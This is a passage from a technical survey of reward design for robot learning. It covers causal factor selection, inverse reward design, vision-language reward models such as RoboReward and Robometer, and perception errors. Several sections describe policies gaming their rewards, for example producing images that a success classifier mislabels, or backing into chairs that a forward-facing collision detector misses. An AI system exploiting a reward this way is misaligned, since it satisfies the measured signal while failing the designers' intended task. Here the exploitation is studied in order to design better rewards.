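The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until it yields no more basic objective. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time", and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds. Some measures are only proxies. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), which would also penalise a car that brakes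 hard to avoid a crash. Where a measure is easy to game, they advise using several, so that gaming all of them requires roughly the right behaviour.

This usually produces too many measures for a reward, and some of them overlap. The designer then draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and gives each measure a cost, such as the expense of collecting it. A measure is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. The aim is to cover everything that matters at the lowest total cost.

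Suppose discomfort has two causes, hard braking and swerving. Asking passengers about their comfort costs 10, measuring braking costs 2 and measuring swerving costs 3. The cheapest way to cover both causes is to measure braking and swerving, for a total of 5. If measuring swerving cost 9, the total would be 11, and asking the passengers would be cheaper. Using either the passengers' answers or the two measurements, but not both, should also prevent the kind of double counting that Knox and colleagues checked for in driving rewards.

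Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers everything required exactly when it blocks every path from a root cause to a required measure. Finding the cheapest selection is therefore a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly even for large graphs.

However, replacing an outcome with its causes has drawbacks. Rewarding gentle braking is closer to rewarding a method than rewarding comfort is, and the designer may miss a cause. Even if the list of causes is complete, a weighted sum of braking and swerving can't capture the discomfort of both at once if it exceeds the sum of the discomfort each causes alone.

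The last step fits the weights through comparisons, as in the speed-and-comfort example. The questions are made up, much like "would you rather" questions, so the designer can place each cut near the centre of the weights that remain possible. The number of questions needed is O(n log κ), where

κ = nR/ε

Here n is the number of factors, R is the size of the region in which the search starts, and ε is the acceptable error. With five factors, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 500 and its base-2 logarithm is about 9. This gives 5 × 9 = 45 questions, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves out. Lowering ε to 0.001 adds only about 17 to the 45.

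This bound comes from older work on optimisation, and the paper's own proof concerns only the choice of factors. The framework assumes that the designer knows which measures causally affect which others, that a weighted sum can express what people want, and that people always answer according to their true weights. Shi and Knox report no experiments.

The assumption about answers is the most doubtful. Suppose a passenger's true ratio of comfort to speed is 1.4, and the passenger mistakenly rejects the (+3, −2) ride. The range shrinks to between 1.5 and 2, which excludes the true value. Later questions only divide this remaining range, so no answer can contradict the mistake, and the estimate can get no closer than 1.5. Shi and Knox present the absence of contradictions as an advantage, but with real people, a contradiction would be a useful warning. The method of Bıyık and colleagues is safer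 here because a mistaken answer lowers the probability of the true weights but not to zero, so later answers can raise it again.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that someone has already written can also help to find the weights, through the inverse reward design of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training, the probability that w are the weights the designer really intended is proportional to

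P(w) · exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before anyone has seen the written reward. φ is the average factor totals of a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment, and w·φ is the return that this behaviour would earn under the weights w. β represents the designer's competence, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would give a high return to almost any behaviour. The written reward enters the formula only through φ, so only the behaviour it produced in training matters.

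The test case is a grid called Lavaland. A designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and trains it on a map of dirt and grass. The robot then has to cross a map where 5% of the squares are lava. The training map had no lava, so φ carries no information about it, and a large penalty for lava is as plausible as none. To plan for the worst case, the robot draws a sample of plausible weights and scores each square by the lowest reward any of them gives, so it goes around the lava.

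In that version, the robot has a factor for lava, which is unrealistic if the designer forgot that lava exists. The researchers therefore ran a harder version, in which the robot received 50 sensor readings per square. These readings were simulated random numbers, not camera images, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a weighted sum of the readings that gave about +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Many other weighted sums give nearly the same rewards on these three terrains but different rewards for lava, so planning for the worst again kept the robot away from most of the lava. A robot that simply maximized the written reward entered lava more often.

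The results were worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then assigned rewards to the labels. The classifier had no label for lava, and it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square as a target.

Planning for the worst can also make the robot miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they suggest having it ask the designer about such cases. They had not tested the method on people.

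Designers who tune one set of reward weights for several environments often fix the behaviour in one and break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested an alternative on people. Participants used sliders to set the weights separately for each environment, and the method combined the results by treating each set of weights as evidence about a common reward. Thirty people did this for a grid world and 60 for a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Setting the weights separately took 51% less time on average than tuning one set for all environments. It also cut regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour, by 70% in new environments.

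The advantage was clearest when each environment contained only some of the factors. When all were present, participants had to balance every weight each time, and the two methods did about equally well. Participants also saw the motion they were supposed to produce, so the study measures how well people can turn a known goal into weights. It doesn't test the harder task of deciding what the goal is.

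### Missing factors

None of these methods can make up for a factor that nobody named. Suppose two trips by the delivery robot both make 100 metres of progress, hit nothing and use 40 watt-hours, but one of them crosses a flower bed. The difference between their returns is

w₁·0 + w₂·0 + w₃·0 = 0

whatever the weights are. If 100 out of 100 people prefer the trip that stays on the path, the fitted model will still put the chance at 50%, and collecting more answers won't help.

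The missing factor can also distort the other factors' weights. If going around flower beds usually takes more energy, people who choose the detour will look as if they don't mind using energy, and the fitted energy weight will be too small.

The harm from leaving out a factor depends on what it would have captured. Abbeel and Ng proved that if the factors fail to capture some part of the true reward, the learned policy's loss is at most proportional to the largest reward error in any state. Leaving out a slight preference for one lane does little harm, but leaving out lava could destroy the robot. In principle, a designer could make any reward expressible by giving every combination of state and action its own factor, but would then have to learn a separate weight for each combination from the demonstrations or answers.

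Sometimes the chosen factors contain the necessary information, but a weighted sum can't use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method would probably fail if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values. In their pictures, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. A weighted sum of the three colour values therefore gives yellow the combined score of red and green, so if lava and grass both have negative scores, the target must score lower than either.

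*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes part of this restriction. The written reward is still a weighted sum of chosen factors, but the intended reward can come from any set of rewards whose probabilities are feasible to compute. The intended reward can therefore include a factor missing from the written one, provided someone describes a set of rewards that includes that factor.

A designer can at least find out that something is missing by showing people whole trips. If people consistently prefer one of two trips with equal factor values, the list of factors is incomplete. The designer can't learn this from Shi and Knox's made-up questions if people see only the values of the chosen factors, because those questions never show the flower bed.

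Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, consider a factory robot learning to attach a chair leg. Useful factors would include the angle of the leg and the orientation of the chair, but a robot that has never assembled a chair probably won't have either programmed in. The designer can learn the missing factors from data or stop relying on a list of factors. Mehta and Losey take the second approach. They train a neural network to compute the reward from the positions of the robot and the objects around it, and treat any known factors as optional extra inputs.

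## Learning a reward from images and video

Mehta and Losey's network still needs measurements of where the robot and the objects around it are. A reward model for images needs only a camera and, usually, a written description of the task.

The methods from before 2025 are now history. Current models reuse many of their ideas, though, and have some of the same faults.

### Classifying images as success or failure

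*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration of this approach on a real robot arm. The user supplies 80 images of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster. A neural network called a classifier learns to tell these images from others, and outputs the probability p that a new image shows success. The reward is essentially log p, which rises from −4.6 when p is 0.01 to −0.7 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 1. The arm can therefore gain reward by getting closer to the goal before it has finished the task.

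The policy learns to produce images that the classifier mislabels as successes. A classifier that wrongly accepts one failure in a hundred will perform very well on randomly chosen images, but training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including images unlike any the classifier was trained on. When Singh and colleagues trained a classifier in advance and didn't update it during policy training, the resulting policies succeeded in 0% of trials on all three of their real tasks.

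They used two remedies together. They kept retraining the classifier, with images from the policy's own attempts as examples of failure. They also had the robot show the user an image at regular intervals and ask whether it showed success. The robot chose the image with the highest predicted success since the last question, because any false success that the policy could exploit would be among the high-scoring images. Choosing the image with the least certain classification worked poorly.

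With both the questions and the constant retraining, the arm succeeded in all ten trials of each task: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book on a shelf. Each task took 25 to 75 questions and one and a half to four hours of practice. The success rate fell to 0% on the bookshelf task without the constant retraining, and to 0% on the mug task without the questions.

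The researchers also tried a crude hand-written reward on the cloth task, based on the distance from the gripper to a target position. The gripper went straight to the target, and the cloth did not end up draped over the box. A designer with sensors on the cloth could have written a better reward, but a camera and a classifier make those sensors unnecessary. The classifier had another advantage on the bookshelf task. It could accept a book in any of several empty slots, whereas a reward for matching one goal picture would have required one particular slot.

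### Comparing an image with a written goal

A classifier of this kind needs new images and new answers for every task. A vision-language model (VLM), which handles both images and text, can use a sentence describing the task instead. CLIP, an early VLM, has one network that turns an image into a long list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training on captioned images makes the lists for a matching image and caption point in similar directions.

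Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP as a reward model with no further training. The reward is

R(s) = (g · x) / (‖g‖ · ‖x‖)

where g is the list for the written goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and x is the list for an image of the situation s. This is the cosine of the angle between the two. With lists of only two numbers, a goal of (1, 0) and an image of (0.6, 0.8) would give a reward of 0.6. An image of (0.8, 0.6) would give 0.8.

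Much of x describes things that have nothing to do with the goal, like the colour of the floor. The researchers therefore offer a version with a second sentence that describes the neutral situation, such as "a humanoid robot". After scaling all the lists to length 1, they draw a line through the two sentences and find the point p on it nearest to x. The reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ · ‖α·p + (1 − α)·x − g‖²

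Setting α = 0 gives the plain cosine similarity, while α = 1 makes the reward depend only on the position along the line from "neutral" to "goal". Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

On a simulated humanoid, the plain version taught five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. Hands on hips had a 64% success rate, while crossed arms and standing on one leg had 0%. One researcher judged the recordings and counted a run as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

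The results depended heavily on the size of the CLIP model and on the simulator's colours and camera angle, which are unrelated to the task. The researchers tried four sizes of CLIP on kneeling, and all but the largest had a 0% success rate. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the largest reached only 36%. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and also improving the camera angle raised it to 100%.

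*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) extended the same approach, training one agent to follow thousands of written goals. But according to *Preference VLM* (2025), the similarity between an image and a sentence is often too coarse a reward for tasks that involve handling objects, and on a video of an expert it only partly tracks the expert's progress.

### Having a VLM compare images

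Later VLMs could answer questions, so researchers could have them stand in for the person in preference learning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, gave a VLM two images from a policy's attempts and a sentence describing the goal. The VLM first described how well each image met the goal. It then read its own description and answered that the first image was better, the second was better, or there was no clear difference. The method threw away the pairs with no clear difference and fitted a neural network to the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula, just as if a person had compared trips by the delivery robot. That network supplied the reward. As the policy improved, it produced new images for the VLM to compare. (In other work, a VLM's verdict guides a language model that writes reward code.)

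Across seven simulated tasks, this method beat both CLIP and having the same VLM score each image between 0 and 1. CLIP succeeded only on the easiest task, balancing a pole. Direct scoring failed on opening a drawer because the VLM apparently gave nearly every image a 0. The network trained on those scores learned to output 0 for everything, which left the policy with nothing to learn from.

Wang and colleagues also used the simulator's hand-written reward to make the comparisons, which should have given the best results. The VLM's comparisons worked as well or better on six of the seven tasks. They worked better for sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the hand-written reward also gave the robot credit for grasping the cube, a method the task doesn't require.

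The VLM was right more often than wrong on every task, but it made more mistakes when the two images showed similar progress. The learned reward was also noisy, rising and falling many times during an expert's run. The researchers made the experiment easier by giving the policy exact positions from the simulator, so only the reward came from images. On three of the tasks, they also made the robot invisible so that the VLM could see the object.

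*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) used the same procedure to add rewards to an existing real-world dataset. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) went back to rating one piece of behaviour at a time and reports that this makes better use of the VLM than comparisons do. It is still unclear whether to ask for ratings or comparisons.

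### Time order as a stand-in for progress

Much of the current work trains VLMs to output a progress score, a number indicating how far a task has advanced. This is one way to address sparse rewards. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a progress score can show when a robot is standing still or undoing its own work.

The training frames need progress labels, and paying people to label every frame is expensive. The usual shortcut is to assume that later frames in a successful video are closer to completion. For *Large Reward Models* (2026), Wu, Yuan and colleagues used videos from 24 datasets of robots, people handling objects, and simulations. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They trained one version of a VLM to output the progress label, another to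 judge whether the task was complete, and a third to pick which of two frames was closer to the goal.

These labels are often wrong. If a robot spends eight seconds looking for a cup and two seconds picking it up, the frame just before it touches the cup gets a label of 0.8. Training on such labels only reduced the VLM's average error from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, a model that always answered 0.5 would have had an error of about 0.27. The order of the VLM's scores was evidently more reliable than their size. On attempts by a robot policy in simulation, the scores had a correlation of roughly 0.6 with signals from the simulator's exact state.

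The shortcut also affects a common test of these models, which measures the correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames in successful videos. A model that scored frames only by elapsed time would get a perfect 1. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *TOPReward* that a model can do well on this test even if it gives the same scores for every instruction.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence of this problem in *Robometer*. They trained a VLM on progress labels alone and tested it on robots and scenes it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with time order, but when it ranked failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task, its agreement with the correct ranking was only 0.31 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation). They then added failed attempts to the training videos and a second training goal, picking the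 better of two videos. Agreement on ranking rose to 0.64, while the correlation with time order barely changed, at 0.94.

Comparisons help here because they only require knowing that a failed attempt was worse than a success, not how much progress it made. Liang and colleagues also play parts of successful videos backwards, with falling progress labels, so that the training data includes examples of progress being undone. They also pair videos with the wrong instruction and label the progress as 0. Labels based on elapsed time would be wrong in both cases.

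### RoboReward

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) also started from the shortage of failures. Most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations because people collected them for robots to imitate. The researchers turned these successes into examples of failure in two ways.

The researchers used two methods to turn videos of successful trials into examples of failure and partial success. The first was to keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a success if that was the instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Language models proposed the new instructions, and a VLM checked that each one matched its score. The second method was to keep the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ends before the robot finishes the task. The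 researchers also added RoboArena, a collection of real robot trials that includes natural failures and progress scores given by people.

This gave 45,072 training examples, each with a video, an instruction and a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The researchers trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on these examples. The trained model takes an instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and outputs one score.

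The five-point scale was chosen after experiments in simulation. Policies learned clearly more slowly from a learned reward that only marked success or failure than from one that measured progress. A continuous progress score worked no better than a five-point scale, which people find easier to apply consistently. More accurate reward models also led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

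The test set has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with tasks that do not appear in the training set. A person checked every label. Models are ranked by mean absolute error, so answering 4 when the right score is 5 counts as an error of 1. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was next with 0.691, followed by GPT-5 with 0.811 and the smaller RoboReward model with 0.845. The worst model had an error of 1.607. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

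A lead of 0.026 is small, but the test may favor GPT-5 mini. Lee and colleagues used that model to filter the made-up failures before a person saw them, discarding examples whose score it rejected. On the RoboArena episodes, where people gave the original scores, the gap is wider, at 0.768 against 0.862. None of the 22 ranked models is more recent than January 2026.

Training the smaller model without the made-up failures raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450, and leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. The three versions had about the same error on RoboArena episodes, so the made-up failures helped on the many other robots, for which the original data had no failures.

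They then trained a real robot arm with the larger model's scores, starting from a policy that had learned by imitation. On picking up a toy monkey and moving it onto a towel, success rose from 5% to 50% with the learned reward and to 75% with rewards given by a person. On opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80% with the learned reward and to 90% with the human one. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, success reached only 10% on the first task and 45% on the second.

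Each of these percentages comes from 20 trials. The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be luck, since successes rose from 1 to 10 on the first task and from 2 to 16 on the second. The gap between learned and human rewards is two trials on the drawer task and five on the monkey task, so either gap could be chance.

### Newer models and conflicting results

RoboReward soon had competitors, including Robometer, the model trained on both progress and comparisons. Robometer learned from over a million videos of successful and failed attempts by 21 kinds of robot, and it outputs a progress score and a success prediction for every frame. On a real robot arm, its scores raised the success rate on a single-stage task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice, while RoboReward's scores raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the arm reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at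 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. However, they used the smaller RoboReward model and relied on it to decide when an attempt was over, although its makers had trained it to score finished attempts.

TOPReward needs no reward training at all. Chen and colleagues give a VLM the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and ask whether the statement is true. They don't read the VLM's answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the VLM gives to "True" as its next word:

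r = log p("True" | video so far, instruction)

As that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2 to 0.9, the reward rises from −4.6 to −1.6 to −0.1. The idea is that a VLM may understand a video well but be bad at writing percentages. On successful videos from the researchers' own benchmark, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with time order, compared with 0.86 for Robometer and 0.32 for an older method that asks the same VLM to write percentages.

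Yet Liang and colleagues measured a correlation of only about 0.4 for TOPReward on their videos, using a VLM of the same family and size. The two teams used different videos and slightly different correlation measures, which may explain part of the gap. The prompt format may also matter, since Chen and colleagues found that putting the question in a chat format can make the scores substantially worse.

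Wu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They took one policy that had learned by imitation and continued its training on simulated tasks with different rewards, keeping the rest of the set-up the same:

| Reward used for further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
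| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward, from privileged state | 60.7% |

Two of the learned rewards made the policy worse. TOPReward came last here despite its excellent correlation with time order, which is another reason to distrust that test. However, the differences are small, and the researchers trained only one policy per reward, so a second round of training might change the order. A further concern is that Robometer, TOPReward and the progress model each came out ahead in tests run by their own makers. The table suggests that a learned reward can come close to one based on exact state, but not reliably.

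Learned rewards that measure different things need their weights balanced, just as hand-chosen factors do. In the same experiments, when Wu and colleagues simply added their rewards for progress, completion and comparison, the policy reached 55.3%, lower than with any one of them alone.

On real robots, the researchers used progress scores more cautiously, to select attempts for the policy to imitate. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the policy on the better ones. Over 60 trials per task, success rose on all four, including from 47% to 62% on opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% on pulling a tissue out of a box. When an untrained VLM scored the same attempts instead, success reached 95% on the tissue task but fell to 18% on the drawer.

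### How visual reward models fail

The most damaging error is a high score for a failure. Lee and colleagues show two examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one, the gripper slips to the side of a drawer handle and the drawer stays shut, but the model gives 5 out of 5. In the other, the robot holds a toy monkey above a towel without putting it down, and the model again gives 5. When asked to describe the first video, the model correctly listed the objects on the table but then described a firm grasp and a pull that never happened, apparently because such videos usually end that way.

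The same model gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer. An error like this slows learning, but it is less dangerous than a false success because the policy gets no extra reward for causing it. As the 2019 experiments showed, training pushes a policy toward false successes, and the average error over a fixed set of videos can't show how many of them the policy will find.

Accuracy also varies greatly between datasets. The larger RoboReward model has an average error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot. On a third set, its error is 1.20, compared with 0.28 for GPT-5. The sets differ in robot, scene and camera position at once, so it's difficult to say which of these causes the variation in error. Anyone using such a model on a new robot should first test it on videos from that robot, including failed attempts.

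Many tasks can't be judged from the current view alone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick up and place several objects. The first and second picks can look nearly identical, though one comes near the start of the task and the other much later. A model that is given only a short stretch of video may score them the same. Robometer uses frames from as far back as the start of the attempt, but only a small sample of them, and its makers warn that it can miss key events in very long tasks.

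Rewards learned from images and video can also be slow to compute, whereas a hand-written sum of factors takes almost no time. Wu and colleagues timed one progress score at about 0.36 seconds. Their simulated training ran for roughly 768,000 steps, so scoring every step, one after another, would take 77 hours. They instead computed a score every tenth step and reused it in between, which cuts the time to under eight hours and did not harm the results. Their comparison model writes out its reasoning before it answers and needs about seven seconds per score, so scoring every tenth step would still take more than six days.

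Cameras can miss information needed to judge a robot's attempt at a task. The robot's own arm may hide the object at the end of an attempt, which is one reason Wu and colleagues average the three highest scores from a recording instead of relying on the last. Contact forces and the firmness of a grip are harder to deal with because they can't be seen from any camera angle. Liang and colleagues note that their model may miss a failure caused by these factors until it has a visible effect, such as the object falling. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining images with force and touch sensors.

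Even an accurate reward model can reward the wrong thing if the instruction leaves something out. Rocamonde and colleagues warned of this in 2023 and expected the risk to grow as tasks became more complex. RoboReward's five-point scale compares the final state with the instruction, so a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the towel could still earn a 5 if the monkey ends up in the right place. A designer who cares about the glass has to mention it in the instruction, which the model may not account for, or add a separate penalty for collisions.

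## Obtaining reward factors from images and sensor data

A collision penalty can protect the glass only if something detects the collision. A simulator provides this information directly, but a designer with only a camera has to extract it from images. Usually, a perception step turns pixels or other sensor readings into named quantities, and a second step weights and sums them as before. This works, but measurement errors affect the reward, and the reward still omits anything the perception step doesn't measure.

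### From pixels to a number

Some factors are easy to measure. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) measured how well a real robot arm had straightened a rope. They used colour detection to track the rope's ends and midpoint, then divided its length at the end of the attempt by its maximum length. They used this number to test finished policies, but it could also serve as a reward factor.

Other factors need a trained detector, which will make mistakes. Suppose collisions have a weight of −5 and the detector misses 2% of them at random. The average penalty for a real collision is then 0.98 × (−5) = −4.9. This changes the robot's best choice only where a collision would gain it between 4.9 and 5 points. The designer can correct for the missed collisions by setting the weight to about −5.1.

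The same 2% miss rate does far more damage if the misses have a common cause. Suppose the camera faces forward, so the detector never registers bumps from behind, and these made up 2% of the collisions in the test recordings. The robot then receives no penalty for backing into a chair. If doing so saves time worth 1 point, the true return changes by 1 − 5 = −4, but the computed return rises by 1. Training will favour backing into chairs, and most of the robot's collisions may soon be ones the detector misses. Policies exploit image classifiers in the same way.

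False alarms also affect what the robot learns. If the detector wrongly reports a collision on 0.1% of steps, the robot loses an average of 5 points on a 1,000-step trip, the same as the penalty for one real collision. On a 2,000-step trip it loses 10, so it learns to prefer short routes even where a longer one is safer.

An error in a factor changes the reward by that error times the factor's weight, so the most heavily weighted factors need the most accurate detectors. The designer can test a collision detector separately from the rest of the reward, ideally on recordings of the latest policy.

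### Teaching a robot a missing factor

A designer can build a detector only for a factor that someone has thought of. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot's user add a factor later. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot has factors for its distance from the table and for keeping the cup upright, but none for the laptop.

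The robot first checks whether its existing factors can explain the push. It assumes that a person chooses a motion with probability proportional to exp(β·R), where R is the motion's return and β measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. If some set of weights explains the push well, the estimate of β is high and the robot only adjusts its weights. If no set does, the estimate is low, and the robot asks the person to teach it a new factor if the estimate is below a chosen threshold.

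The person does this by guiding the arm from states where the missing factor is strong to states where it is weak. For the laptop, they place the gripper directly above it and move the gripper away until the distance feels safe. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions. Bobu and colleagues call these recordings feature traces.

A neural network then learns the factor from the order of states along each trace. It is trained to give each state a higher value than any later state in that trace, using the Bradley–Terry formula with factor values in place of returns.

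The traces in one experiment had 39 states on average. A trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give 7,410. The method also treats all starting states as equal and all end states as equal, which adds 90 ties. The comparisons within a trace overlap heavily, but they give the network much more information than a single judgment of which of two trips was better.

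Finally, the robot adds the new factor with a weight of 0 and returns to the original push. For a reward that the robot maximises, the update is

new weight = old weight + α · (factor total after the push − factor total before it)

where α is a small step size. Suppose the planned motion had a total of 6 for closeness to the laptop and the corrected motion has a total of 2. With α = 0.1, the weight becomes 0 + 0.1 × (2 − 6) = −0.4, and the robot plans a new motion that keeps away from the laptop.

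Bobu and colleagues taught six factors to a real seven-joint arm. One was a personal space that extends farther in front of a person than to the side. They tested the learned factors on 10,000 arm positions, many far from any trace. The factors were much more accurate than an untrained network, and most of them improved with more traces. The network learned only the rough shape of the hardest factor, which penalized hitting either of two objects and, less heavily, passing between them.

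The researchers then compared the method with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, using the raw state and the known factors as inputs. In three tasks, each with one factor missing, the reward with the taught factor was closer to the true reward at every amount of data. It also improved with more data, while the network's reward did not. This was despite the demonstrations containing more states (61 on average) than the traces.

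In a user study, 12 people taught three factors with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor instead of using the real robot. Their factors were less accurate than the experts' but far better than untrained ones. Rewards built on them were still closer to the true reward than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which factors to teach and used expert corrections to set the weights. The study therefore suggests that people can teach a factor once they know what it is, but it doesn't test whether they can work out which factor is missing.

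In a longer follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach every factor from scratch before demonstrating the task. This usually worked better than learning the whole reward from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the factors in simulation.

The method has not solved the problem for cameras. In 2021, its raw state was 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the gripper. Even with so few inputs, the network learned accidental correlations, so the researchers gave it only positions or only orientations, depending on the factor. A colour image of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 numbers, so the researchers suggest compressing images into fewer numbers first.

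### Factors written by a vision-language model

A VLM can also propose the factors, so people don't have to think of them all. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024) combine this with inverse reinforcement learning in *ELEMENTAL*. They use demonstrations to set each factor's weight because they expect language models to be poor at numerical trade-offs.

The VLM receives the simulator's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. It writes a Python function that computes several factors, which start with equal weights. The system trains a policy and, like earlier methods, adjusts the weights to bring the policy's average factor totals closer to those of the demonstrations. After repeating this for a while, the system gives the VLM both sets of totals, and the VLM revises its function.

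The researchers tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated tasks, with five demonstrations per task from trained policies. They compared it with EUREKA, a method in which a language model writes the whole reward, including the weights. ELEMENTAL did better on eight tasks, and its average improvement across all nine was 42.3%. That average counts one task as a 100% improvement because EUREKA produced no working reward for it. The median improvement was 24%. Each method's scores are the best of three runs. ELEMENTAL took 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for EUREKA.

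Another of their comparisons better shows the value of factors. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, without factors from a VLM, did little better than random actions on most of the tasks. On the pole-balancing task, it scored 28, compared with 25 for random actions and 234 for ELEMENTAL.

The pictures helped more on some tasks than on others. Without them, the score for opening a cabinet fell from 0.36 to 0, but the score for a walking four-legged robot fell only from 8.49 to 8.16. Pictures of random behaviour led to a better score on the pole task than pictures of good behaviour (269 against 234), so some of these differences are probably noise.

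ELEMENTAL uses images to help the VLM select reward factors, but the function computes their values from the simulator's exact state. A real robot would still need a perception step.

### Using language to pick out what matters

An instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" identifies which measurements a robot should use, even if it doesn't give a formula. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses such instructions to learn a reward for a robot arm that hands over a mug. The arm's state consists of 19 numbers describing the gripper, a person, a laptop and a table. For each demonstration, a language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

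The reward is a neural network, and the markings affect its training. The method randomly changes an irrelevant number and adds a penalty of

|r(changed state) − r(original state)|

so the network learns to ignore that number. Simply deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked poorly, because the language model sometimes marked a relevant one by mistake. With the penalty, the demonstrations can still teach the network to use it.

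A network that received the instruction but not the markings needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as one with the markings. On a real robot arm, the markings reduced regret by 44.8% compared with the network without them, and perfect markings would have reduced it by 59.4%.

The language model made more errors when the instruction was vague. With clear instructions, it found all the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "stay away", that share rose to nearly half, and the model missed 9% of the relevant numbers. Hwang and colleagues therefore had a language model compare each demonstration with the shortest path. If the arm swings wide of the table, for instance, "stay away" probably refers to the table. With this comparison, the share of marked numbers that were irrelevant fell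 to about 30%, but the model missed 12% of the relevant ones.

A reward model can also select among named factors when the input includes an image. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for tasks that combine images and text, using 321,000 preference pairs labeled for 21 named criteria. For each input, the model selects the relevant criteria, such as hallucination or reasoning, and weights them. It did better than other open reward models on several benchmarks. A person can see which criterion lowered a score, but a neural network still judges each criterion and may not measure what its name describes.

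### Separating the hand from the scene

Many videos show people opening drawers, but a reward model trained on them may fail on a robot because a gripper doesn't look like a hand. Hands also hide the objects they touch. In *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023) address both problems by separating the agent from the environment in each image before learning the reward.

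One model finds the hand's outline. Another removes the hand and fills in the gap, partly by copying the background from earlier frames. Removing the hand also removes its position, which is needed to tell whether it is getting closer to the drawer, so the researchers mark its highest point with a green dot. They process a robot's images in the same way, using the same green dot to mark the gripper.

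They trained rewards on 1,028 kitchen clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges. Each reward estimates progress from a single image. They tested the rewards on 25 recordings of a mechanical grabber doing the same tasks, and measured the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames:

| Images used for the reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original images | 0.558 |
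| Hand removed | 0.605 |
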